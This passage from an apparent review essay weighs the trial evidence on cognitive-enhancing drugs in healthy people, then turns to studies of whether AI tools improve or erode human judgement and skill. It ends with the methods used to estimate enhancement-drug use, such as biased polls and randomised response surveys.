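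Franke and colleagues then removed the games lost on time, about 6% of the total. In the remaining 2,876 games, players scored significantly higher on methylphenidate and modafinil than on placebo. According to *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology, the gain was about as large as the advantage of always playing white, which improves the chance of winning by around 5%.

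The full set of games supports a rather different conclusion from the press release. The drugs caused some of the losses on time, so excluding those games removes part of the drugs' disadvantage while keeping their benefit. The analysis without those games does suggest that slower play could help when the clock allows it. But in a 15-minute game or a timed examination, running out of time still counts against the player or student.

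Mihailov and Savulescu (2018), in *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, doubt that the players were thinking more deeply. They suggest that the drugs only curbed the urge to move too quickly, which coaches already teach beginners to resist. Professionals know how to use their time, so they might gain nothing. The chess trial can't settle this, because its participants were amateurs. But in both the chess and knapsack trials, modafinil failed to produce the clear benefit on complex tasks that one would expect from Battleday and Brem's review.

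### Restoring performance and raising it

The case for modafinil is stronger when people are short of sleep. Mihailov and Savulescu distinguish drugs that make someone "better than baseline" from drugs that sustain the baseline in bad conditions. A doctor might score 100 on a test when rested, 80 after a night awake, and 95 after a night awake if given modafinil. A trial that compared tired doctors on modafinil with tired doctors on placebo would show a real gain of 15 points, but not that the drug could raise anyone's score above 100. To find that out, researchers would also have to give modafinil to rested doctors.

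*Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) describes several trials in pilots. Ten pilots who stayed awake for 37 hours rated themselves more alert, vigorous and confident on 100 mg of modafinil. Six others, who flew a helicopter simulator during two 40-hour periods without sleep, reported fewer problems with mood and alertness on 200 mg than on placebo. In a similar trial, 18 helicopter pilots reported that modafinil maintained their alertness, thinking and awareness of the situation.

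These results are encouraging for anyone who has to stay awake, but much of the evidence consists of pilots' own ratings, and a pilot who feels alert may still react slowly. Flying a simulator also differs from diagnosing a patient, so the trials offer only indirect support for giving the drug to a night-shift doctor.

Sources disagree about how modafinil compares with caffeine. Al-Shargie and colleagues say that 50 tired volunteers did better on 200 or 400 mg of modafinil than on 600 mg of caffeine, a very large dose. Repantis and colleagues say that 200 mg of modafinil and 600 mg of caffeine have comparable effects in people short of sleep. Sleep may be a better remedy than drugs, as Mihailov and Savulescu cite evidence that naps maintain performance more effectively than either modafinil or amphetamine.

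Repantis and colleagues suggest that restoring a tired person may not count as enhancement, since sleep deprivation isn't a normal state. A hospital has little reason to care about the label if patients are safer, but it has to avoid using evidence from exhausted people to justify giving the drug to rested ones. The US approval of modafinil for shift work disorder also doesn't show that the drug makes an alert worker sharper.

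### Who gains may depend on ability

The reversal in the knapsack trial fits a pattern other researchers have reported. According to Mihailov and Savulescu, many studies found that methylphenidate improved working memory in people who started with poor scores but impaired it in people who started with good ones. Modafinil also seemed to help people with high IQs less. One proposed explanation is that low performers have too little dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain that supports planning, and that the drug corrects this shortage but pushes people who already have the right amount past it.

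However, a trial of Adderall in Ilieva's 2014 dissertation found no sign that the drug's effect depended on how well people performed without it. Repantis and colleagues found no such dependence either, but most of their volunteers had high intelligence scores, which left few low performers for comparison.

Some of the positive results could also be partly artificial. Repantis and colleagues describe a study in which methylphenidate and modafinil sped up visual processing only in people who had done badly on placebo. Most people who do badly on a given day because they are unlucky or distracted will do better on another day, whatever they take. Researchers can avoid mistaking this improvement for an effect of the drug by measuring ability on a separate day, before the trial starts. The pattern may well be real, but a regulator can't yet say which people would benefit from a particular drug.

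If ability does matter, Adderall might be harming the best students' work and helping struggling students. That would complicate the usual picture of an ambitious student using it to pull ahead.

### Why people believe the drugs work

People may keep taking the drugs, even if the average benefit is so small, because they feel cleverer than they are. Ilieva, Boland and Farah (2012) tested this explanation in *Objective and subjective cognitive enhancing effects of mixed amphetamine salts*. In a double-blind crossover trial, they gave healthy young adults Adderall and placebo and used 13 measures of memory, self-control, creativity, intelligence and scholastic achievement. Adderall did not significantly improve any of them, but the participants believed it had helped. The trial was large enough to detect medium effects but could have missed small ones.

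Weyandt and colleagues found a similar difference between the drug's effects on mood and on ability, but not the same false belief. Their 13 students took 30 mg of Adderall, which raised their heart rates and made them feel much more energetic. Their attention became steadier, but their memory for strings of digits got worse. The students rated the drug's effect on their performance from 1 to 100, where 50 meant no effect, and gave an average of 48 on Adderall and 44 on placebo. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance, but the students evidently weren't convinced that the drug had helped.

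An ordinary trial can't measure the effect of expectation, because everyone knows they might be getting either capsule. In a balanced-placebo experiment, some participants expect the drug and the rest expect a placebo, and within each group some get the drug and others get a placebo. Cropsey and colleagues used this design in *Mixed-amphetamine salts expectancies among college students*. The drug improved only 2 of 31 test results. Students who expected the drug did better, and thought they did, whichever capsule they took.

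Winkler and Hermann (2019), in *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement*, gave 50 adults a drug-free nasal spray of sesame oil and a trace of capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, so that they would feel something happen. Half thought the spray was modafinil, and half thought it was an allergy medicine that reduces alertness. Another 25 got no spray. Those who took the spray waited a minute, then repeated tests of alertness, working memory and attention.

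Expectation had no measurable effect on participants' scores. But the supposed modafinil group rated their improvement 1.16 standard deviations higher than the supposed allergy group did, and felt less tired. Part of that gap may come from people who expected to do worse and thought they had. Other experiments have had different results. In one that Winkler and Hermann describe, people who believed they had taken methylphenidate felt more aroused, but they didn't perform better or think they had.

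So expectation changes how people feel about a drug in only some experiments, and improves their scores in fewer. It could still distort ordinary trials. Most of Weyandt and colleagues' students could probably tell when they had taken 30 mg of Adderall, since it raised their ratings of feeling a drug effect by more than one standard deviation. Once volunteers guess correctly, the trial is no longer blind in practice, and part of any gain may come from confidence.

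The drugs may also help users, but not in the way they think. Ilieva and Farah (2013), in *Enhancement stimulants*, suggest that much of the benefit is motivational. They distinguish a student who can't solve a problem from one who won't make the effort. Laboratory trials may miss a drug's effect on whether someone finishes an essay late at night, because the tests are short and dull and volunteers usually get the same payment however well they do.

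Experiments support this. In a double-blind trial that Ilieva and Farah describe, people chose between an easy button-pressing task for a small reward and a tiring one, done with the little finger, for a larger reward. Amphetamine made them choose the tiring task more often, including when the reward was uncertain. In another experiment, people found mathematics more interesting on methylphenidate. One student told an interviewer that, on Adderall, "I don't mind doing work."

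Ilieva and Farah also asked 40 US undergraduates who had used stimulants without a prescription to rate their effects on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no effect. Attention averaged 6.3, energy 6.2, and alertness and motivation about 6.15 each. The students rated the motivational effects, taken together, slightly higher than the cognitive ones. The group was small, a quarter of them had used the drugs only once, and people who misjudge their memory may misjudge their motivation too. The button-pressing experiment is better evidence because it measured what people did.

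Motivation would help most with work that depends on hours spent, such as memorising vocabulary or checking references. It may not help with everything, since participants in the knapsack trial put in more effort and got slightly worse results.

Some reviews still take the cognitive benefit for granted. Ingegneri, Smeriglio and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”*, warn that cognitive enhancers increase people's abilities but cause as much harm as "real drugs". *Benefits and Harms of 'Smart Drugs' (Nootropics) in Healthy Individuals* more cautiously describes the drugs' efficacy in healthy people as uncertain and any improvement as temporary. A campaign that repeats the claim of a large benefit to warn about the harm could end up promoting the drugs.

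### What a rule-maker should require of a test

A health ministry that wants to know whether methylphenidate helps healthy students enough to justify its risks could start by requiring tasks that resemble their work, such as learning a chapter, writing an essay and sitting a timed paper. Before the trial, the researchers should announce which results will count, and these should include unfinished papers. Otherwise they could report an improvement that appears only when they leave out the students who ran out of time, as happened in the chess analysis.

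The trial should run for weeks, with repeated doses at the times students would actually take them. Researchers could then see whether the gain shrinks and whether students sleep badly and do less on the following days. A comparison group on caffeine would show whether the prescription drug offers anything extra.

The trial would also have to be much bigger than those done so far. A crossover trial would need about 330 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of 0.12. That assumes a correlation of 0.7 between people's scores on the drug and on placebo, the figure Roberts and colleagues used when a study didn't report one. A trial with separate drug and placebo groups would need about 1,100 people in each. If the ministry decided in advance that only a moderate gain of 0.5 would justify the risk, about 65 per group would be enough.

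Larger trials could also report results by ability, measured with a test taken before anyone receives a capsule. An average effect of zero could mean that the drug does nothing, or that it helps weak students and harms strong ones by the same amount, and those findings would justify different advice.

Finally, the researchers should measure students' performance, separately record how much students think they improved, and ask them which capsule they think they took. If students feel much sharper but their marks stay the same, the ministry has learned why the drug sells and can tell students so.

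An ethics committee may refuse to let researchers give healthy students a potentially addictive drug for a whole term. Testing a single dose in a laboratory can't show whether regular use helps, so the ministry would have to make its rule without knowing, and it should admit that.

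## Testing whether an AI tool improves judgement

A careful drug trial records how well people perform on the drug and how well they think they performed. A test of an AI tool must measure how well people decide with it and how much they believe it helped, but also how well they decide once it is gone, because they can lose access at any time and may by then have become worse at working alone.

### A worked example

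Suppose a bank employs 200 credit analysts, who judge whether borrowers will repay. It picks half of them at random and gives them an AI tool for six months. Then it tests everyone on 100 old applications whose outcomes it knows. The analysts who have the tool also judge a second, equally difficult set without it, and estimate how many more decisions per 100 they get right because of the tool.

| What the bank measures | Result per 100 applications |
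|---|---|
| Analysts who never had the tool | 71 correct |
| Analysts using the tool | 80 correct |
| The same analysts without the tool | 66 correct |
| The tool alone | 84 correct |
| Extra correct decisions that users credit to the tool | 16 |

Analysts make nine more correct decisions with the tool than colleagues who never had it, but five fewer when they work without it, because six months of relying on it have weakened their own judgement. They credit the tool with 16 extra correct decisions, nearly twice the actual nine.

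A bank with no control group would also overrate the tool. It would compare the same analysts with and without the tool and find a gap of 14 correct decisions. Five of those would be decisions the analysts got wrong without the tool because they had come to rely on it, but the bank would count them as a benefit.

Whether to buy the tool depends partly on how often it will be available. If analysts can use it for a share *p* of their cases, they get 80*p* + 66(1 − *p*) right per 100 on average, which is more than 71 as long as *p* is above about 36%. Few products are available less often than that, so this calculation favours buying the tool, but it treats all cases alike. The tool might be least reliable in a financial crisis, when borrowers stop behaving as they did in its training data and the bank most needs analysts who can work well without it. The bank should also ask why its analysts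 score 80 with the tool when the tool scores 84 alone.

### Performance with the tool

People usually perform better with AI than without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures. On average, people with AI outscored people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, enough to lift someone from the 50th percentile to the 70th. In their 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of which tested older kinds of AI, the figure was similar, at 0.64.

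The new average is a poor guide to any particular tool's effect. It combines gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality. An estimated 93% of the variation between results also comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance.

Results vary widely in trials with doctors. In 2024 Goh and colleagues asked 50 physicians to diagnose written cases and gave some of them GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review from October 2026, the median reasoning score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. After adjustment, the difference could plausibly have ranged from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review from that month, reports that GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

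The same model helped more when doctors had to decide how to manage a patient. In a trial of 92 physicians, GPT-4 raised scores on five written cases by 6.5 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The doctors who used it also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the gain may have come from the extra thought.

Novices may gain far more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, published in March 2026, reports a trial in which 68 students diagnosed three written cases of joint and immune disease. Students with ChatGPT-4o got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for those with only traditional resources. The students with AI also did better than the AI alone. Three cases are too few to represent a specialty, but a 45-point gap is hard to dismiss.

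How a tool presents its advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (April 2026) reports an experiment in which physicians diagnosed radiology cases with advice from a language model in different formats. Those who got the model's standard answer scored 5 points higher than physicians without advice, and those who got a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher. Either difference could be due to chance, but format had a large effect across the experiment as a whole. A hospital therefore can't assume that its test of one version of a tool applies to a different version it buys.

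Most trials of AI tools outside medicine measure output. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites several. Programmers recruited online finished a task 55.5% faster with the coding assistant Copilot. Developers at large software companies produced 26.8% more with AI code completion, as measured by things such as the changes they submitted. Consultants using AI completed 12.2% more tasks. None of these figures measures whether the programmers chose a sensible design or the consultants gave good advice.

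A trial with small business owners in Kenya comes closer to testing judgement, because the owners had to decide which of GPT-4's suggestions to follow. The advice improved results for owners whose businesses were already doing well and worsened them for the others. In call centres, consulting and legal work, by contrast, less skilled workers tended to gain most. Perhaps weaker performers benefit when the AI gives them a usable answer, but do worse when they have to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

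### Why a person with AI can do worse than the AI alone

Vaccaro and colleagues also compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. People using AI did worse by 0.35 standard deviations. The gap was 0.23 in their 2024 analysis, so newer AI has not removed it.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, describes a task on which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with AI 69%. People were much more accurate with the AI than without it, but they would have been more accurate still if they had accepted all its answers.

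Out of 100 cases, this AI gets 73 right and 27 wrong. A user who rejects ten of its correct answers and fixes six of its wrong ones gets 69 right. To get more than 73 right, the user has to fix more answers than they wrongly reject, which requires being able to tell when the AI is wrong.

People find it harder to use an AI's advice well when the AI is the better judge. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* breaks down the 2024 results by who was stronger alone. The combination beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Apparently, stronger users can pick out the useful advice, while weaker users' corrections make the result worse on balance.

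In one study, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings. A prediction and a reading of the same scan aren't fully independent, because whatever makes the scan misleading can cause errors in both.

The gap between 76% and 92% in Goh's trial could have a similar cause, but the trial did not test for one. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was also exploratory. It gives a hospital a reason to investigate, but not enough evidence to remove the doctor.

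Better ways of combining people and AI might close the gap. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, and people gained more when the AI explained its answer. These are only correlations across experiments that differed in many other ways. A buyer running a trial can at least test the AI alone as well. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI working alone, so for most of the rest nobody knows whether the person added anything.

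### Performance once the tool is gone

Users need skill of their own to catch an AI's mistakes, and there is some evidence that using AI can reduce that skill. The best-known study concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the disease, cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 28 randomized trials in which having the software on raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by a relative 20%.

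*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors performed without AI after they had started using it. Four Polish centres introduced Olympus's ENDO-AID system in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

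The fall is worrying because finding more adenomas prevents more cancer. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so something else could have changed over those months. For instance, the later patients were slightly younger. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that seasonal changes or other differences between patients could still explain it. Doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused deskilling.

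A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with the GI Genius system, then without it again. The team counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, whether or not it was an adenoma.

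| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. They still found slightly more after they stopped using it, but this gain disappeared once the team adjusted for differences between patients. Experienced doctors did not improve with the AI or become measurably worse without it.

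The Norwegian and Polish results could both fit a modest fall in detection, although the two teams counted different things. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian result is compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, but that result is also compatible with a fall as small as 11%. The Norwegian trial provides little evidence on whether beginners keep what they learn, because three of its seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after losing the AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found better results among doctors who had trained with AI and then worked independently, but they looked back at the records of only six doctors.

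People can also fail to learn a skill if AI does the work from the start. Shen and Tamkin tested this in a randomized trial that Anthropic published in January 2026. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

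The AI group scored 50% on average and those who worked alone scored 67%, according to Anthropic's own summary. That gap is 0.74 standard deviations, which would put the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the second group. The gap was largest on debugging, the skill a programmer needs to catch an AI's mistakes. The AI group had encountered fewer errors and so had less practice fixing them. On average they weren't significantly faster either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions.

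How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four participants who had it write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%, almost as much as the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have done better because they were keener to learn.

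The quiz came straight after the tasks, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted. Some longer-term evidence is consistent with the quiz result. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people who practised on the programming site Codeforces between 2018 and 2025. Those whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among people linked to elite contests. Perhaps the elite programmers used AI to practise more, while others used it to avoid practising. In a laboratory study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less. Those who asked did worse once the help was no longer available, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

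Evidence on lost skill will probably remain limited unless employers collect it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that AI companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but show only how they apply the skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure whether people acquire skills, but they are too small to show what is happening across a profession.

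### Whether AI tutors improve unaided work

An AI tutor should be judged by what students can do without it. Early evidence was mixed. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which high school students with unrestricted GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave only hints avoided the harm.

Several larger trials followed in 2026. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes Google's trial in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. In half of the classrooms, teachers spent about half their lessons on activities in which pairs of students worked with Gemini and the class then discussed the results. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo, a tutor that gives hints and withholds answers, in remedial mathematics sessions in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet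 and colleagues, October 2026) reports on a university that randomly chose which instructors' courses got a tutor based on their own materials.

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) instead let instructors design their own tools, such as practice tutors and simulated clients for students to interview. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a trial in England of Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with pupils revising for GCSE science exams, usually taken at 16.

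| Trial | AI and date | Students | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro, October to December 2025 | 1,763 | +0.26 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Khanmigo, 2024 to 2026 | Struggling pupils in 18 middle schools | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o, autumn 2025 | 2,379 | −0.37 among sections of the same course, −0.29 overall |
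| Li and colleagues | Instructors' own designs, spring 2025 to spring 2026 | 7,200 | +0.26 by class, +0.32 by student |
| *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* | Medly, reported September 2026 | 644 | +0.33 |

A gain of 0.26 would move an average student to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would move them to the 36th. Human tutoring typically adds about 0.3. The effects of the AI tools vary widely for one kind of product, and the trials suggest a few reasons why.

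An AI tutor can help only if students use it. In Sierra Leone, 69% of students completed at least the requested 12 hours, because teachers built the lessons around the tutor. In Tennessee, the typical student sent Khanmigo no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and contacted it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The Tennessee students' gains were about what earlier research would predict from the same exercises without AI, so the exercises probably produced them. The Sierra Leone trial can't isolate the AI's effect either, since the lessons also included pair work and class discussion, which may have helped.

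The tutor can also replace useful work. At the university that Liu and colleagues studied, participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations among sections of the same course. About 74% of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11% were for practice or test preparation. Most instructors in Li's trial required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer.

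Li and colleagues credit their success to letting teachers design the tools. That can't be the whole explanation, because the instructors in Liu's trial also chose the tutor's materials and whether it taught directly or coached, though they had fewer options. Li and colleagues also measured learning with exams taken without AI, mostly supervised and on paper, while Liu and colleagues used final course grades. If an instructor gives marks for participation, a student who discusses less online can get a lower grade without having learned less. The exam results are therefore better evidence about unaided ability, and they favour well-designed tutors. The Medly result needs more caution, because 31% of pupils never took the final test and more of them were in the group without the tutor.

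An average gain can still leave some students behind. In Sierra Leone, students who started a standard deviation above the average gained about 0.2 more than average students did. In Liu's trial, the estimated losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for the rest. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that a separate study by one of Liu's team found tentative signs that a little AI maths practice helped struggling middle-school pupils. We cannot yet reliably predict which students will gain.

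### What users believe they gained

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice tested how AI affects programmers' speed. Its first trial ran from February to June 2025 and involved 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 real tasks, and for each task METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools such as Cursor Pro, an AI code editor.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Yet they believed that it had cut their time by 20%, as Dubach (2026) recounts.

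METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the original developers and 4% less for the new ones, though either result could be due to chance. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This suggests that the developers had some idea of where AI would help.

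The true speedup was probably larger, and METR calls its estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore left out many of the people and tasks that benefit most. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. The 19% slowdown is out of date as a description of current tools, but the trial that found it is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge even the direction of an effect.

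Users don't always overrate AI. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the AI group reported learning less than the other group did, and also scored lower on the quiz. In Li's trial, students who said the AI had improved their education outnumbered those who said it had made it worse by about 16 to 1, and exam scores rose. But fewer than half of students answered that survey, and ratings in the ordinary course evaluations did not improve.

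### Comparison with the drugs

AI tools raise people's scores much more than the drugs do. The average gain of 0.53 standard deviations is about two and a half times the average for methylphenidate and more than four times the average for modafinil. No drug trial in healthy people has produced a gain close to the medical students' rise from 32% to 77.5%. However, the comparison overstates AI's advantage, because an AI tool can supply the answer, while a drug can only affect the person's own thinking. The gains that students keep in exams without AI are much closer in size to the best results for the drugs.

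AI can also leave people knowing less, a harm that single-dose drug trials don't find. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who worked with an assistant for an average of about 23 minutes ended up knowing substantially less about programming than those who had worked alone. Volunteers who take one modafinil tablet don't show a similar deficit compared with those who take a placebo.

In other respects the two literatures have the same weaknesses. People who take the drugs or use the AI tools may overestimate how much they have improved, and both literatures show signs that the effect depends on the user's initial ability. Both also rely heavily on short, artificial tasks. Researchers struggle to separate the effect of the drug or tool from the effect of expecting it to help. Volunteers in drug trials can often guess which capsule they took, and participants in the AI trials know whether they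 are using the tool. Budzyń and colleagues note that they couldn't hide the AI from doctors because it marked targets on the screen.

AI results go out of date much faster than drug results, though. Many of the doctors and students in these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. In Sierra Leone the model changed after six weeks of the trial, so the result can't be attributed to a single version of Gemini. A stronger model will probably raise people's scores while they are using it, but it won't necessarily protect their skills. Some participants in Shen and Tamkin's trial seemed to learn by working out what to ask, so the two researchers expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which can do the whole job without waiting for questions.

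## Measuring use and the pressure to use

Students can feel pressure to take a drug that barely works if they think their classmates take it. Anyone who sets rules for an enhancer therefore needs to know how many people use it and, separately, how many of those users would rather not. Researchers have tried for decades to count the users of cognitive enhancement drugs, and some of their mistakes would be easy to repeat when measuring AI use.

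### Who chooses to answer

The best-known figure for use of the drugs comes from an online poll that *Nature* ran after an article on the subject drew a large response. Of the 1,400 people polled, 20% said they had used the drugs. Maher (2008) reported in *Poll results* that 62% of these users had taken methylphenidate and 44% modafinil. The users were split about evenly between those who took drugs daily, weekly, monthly, and once a year or less.

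People who take the drugs had more reason to answer a poll about them. Suppose *Nature* had 100,000 readers, 5,000 of whom used the drugs. If 280 users (5.6%) and 1,120 non-users (1.2%) replied, 20% of the replies would come from users, four times their true share of the readership. Nobody knows how much this skewed the poll, so its 20% figure isn't a reliable estimate of use among scientists in general.

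A bigger sample doesn't solve the problem. Scientific American's *Use of “Smart Drugs” on the Rise* (2018) described an analysis of responses from 15 countries to the Global Drug Survey, an annual anonymous online questionnaire. In 2015, 5% of 79,640 respondents reported using stimulants in the previous year to boost mental performance. In 2017, 14% of 29,758 did. The share rose from 20% to nearly 30% in the United States, from 5% to 23% in the United Kingdom, and from 3% to 16% in France. These figures include the use of illegal stimulants such as cocaine.

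Larissa Maier, the psychologist who led the analysis, acknowledged that people who fill in the questionnaire are more interested in drugs than most. She considered the findings robust because studies of the general population had found similar rates. Those similar rates are better evidence of how common use was than of the reported rise. The second survey had fewer than half as many respondents as the first, and the fivefold increase in France within two years could be partly due to more drug users taking part. Schleim and Quednow (2018), in *How Realistic Are the Scientific Assumptions of the Neuroenhancement Debate?*, had concluded a few months earlier that there was no evidence of a real increase over the previous 20 years.

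### What counts as use

Estimates for students vary widely even within one country. *The Use and Impact of Cognitive Enhancers among University Students* (Sharif, Guirguis and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 5% to 43% for US students who have ever used an enhancer. A single survey can also produce very different figures, depending on what counts as use. *Swiss University Students' Attitudes toward Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement* (Maier, Liakoni and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 3,056 students at three universities. In that survey, 22% had at some time taken a drug to study better, but this figure includes alcohol, cannabis and other recreational drugs. Only 12% had taken a prescription drug for that purpose, and only 7% had done so before their last exam.

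Survey estimates of drug use depend as much on the period asked about as on the drug. Schleim and Quednow describe a study in which 16.2% of students had taken prescription stimulants non-medically at least once. Only 15.5% of that group, or 2.5% of all the students, took them at least two or three times a week. Someone who tried Ritalin once at 19 and someone who takes it every other day both count as "ever" users, though only the second is likely to affect competition within a class.

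Researchers also have to exclude patients and people who took the drug for fun. *Use and misuse of prescription stimulants by university students* reports a 2018 survey of 12,144 students in French-speaking Belgium. It found that 6.9% had taken a prescription stimulant, but about a third of those had done so for medical reasons, leaving 4.5% who had misused one.

Production figures are a poor substitute for surveys. According to Schleim and Quednow, the United States produced about 100,000 kg of methylphenidate and amphetamine in the 1990s and more than 800,000 kg between 2010 and 2016. They attribute most of the increase to medical prescribing. But some patients pass their pills on to others, and nearly half of the users in the Global Drug Survey said they got their drugs from friends.

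Schleim and Quednow found that the largest and most representative student surveys often put non-medical use well below 10%. Singh, Bard and Jackson (2014), in *Robust Resilience and Substantial Interest*, surveyed 877 students in the UK and Ireland and also found that fewer than 10% had ever used modafinil, methylphenidate or Adderall for enhancement. But all these figures depend on students admitting their use.

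### Counting people who hide their use

Franke, Bagusat and colleagues (2013), in *Use of illicit and prescription drugs for cognitive or mood enhancement*, compared two ways of asking surgeons about their drug use. They gave out anonymous questionnaires at five conferences in 2011. When asked directly, 8.9% of the surgeons admitted having ever used a drug for enhancement. The randomised response method gave an estimate of 19.9%.

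The method lets people answer truthfully about drug use without identifying themselves as users. Each surgeon thought of a birthday, such as their own or their mother's. If it fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, they answered a harmless question, whether the birthday was in the first half of the year. If it fell later in the month, they answered the question about drugs. They ticked only "yes" or "no", so nobody else knew which question they had answered.

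Of 1,105 surgeons, 328 ticked "yes". The researchers can estimate how many of those answers concerned birthdays because about 32.9% of dates fall in the first ten days of a month and about 49.6% fall in the first half of the year.

| Question the surgeon answered | Expected number of surgeons | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the birthday in the first half of the year? | 363 | 180 (expected) |
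| Have you ever used drugs for enhancement? | 742 | 148 (the remainder) |
| Both questions | 1,105 | 328 (observed) |

Dividing 148 by 742 gives 19.9%. In general, if *a* is the overall share of "yes" answers, *p* the chance of getting the sensitive question and *h* the chance of a "yes" to the harmless one, the estimated share of users is

(*a* − (1 − *p*)*h*) / *p*.

For the surgeons, that is (0.297 − 0.329 × 0.496) / 0.671, or about 0.199.

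This privacy makes the estimate less precise, because the birthdays add random variation. Franke and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 15.9% to 23.9%. A direct question that everyone answered honestly would have given the same precision with about a third as many surgeons.

The method also relies on people following the instructions. Some surgeons may have been confused or in a hurry and ticked a box at random, which would inflate the estimate. But if the true rate were 8.9%, about 27% of the surgeons would have had to answer at random to produce 328 "yes" answers. That seems high for doctors, so at least part of the gap probably comes from concealment. The two questions were also worded slightly differently. Only 957 surgeons answered the direct one, so some users may have hidden their use by leaving it blank. Franke and colleagues also cite a review of 38 validation studies in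 which randomised response gave more valid results than other methods.

The figure of one surgeon in five is for lifetime use, so it doesn't show how many operate on stimulants. The surgeons were 43 years old on average, while those who admitted use had started at about 24, perhaps often as students. When asked directly, 3.0% reported use in the past year and 0.8% in the past week. Franke and colleagues did not ask whether anyone had taken a drug before an operation. Nearly two-thirds of the questionnaires were also not returned, and randomised response cannot make up for people who don't reply.

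### Motives, stress and felt pressure

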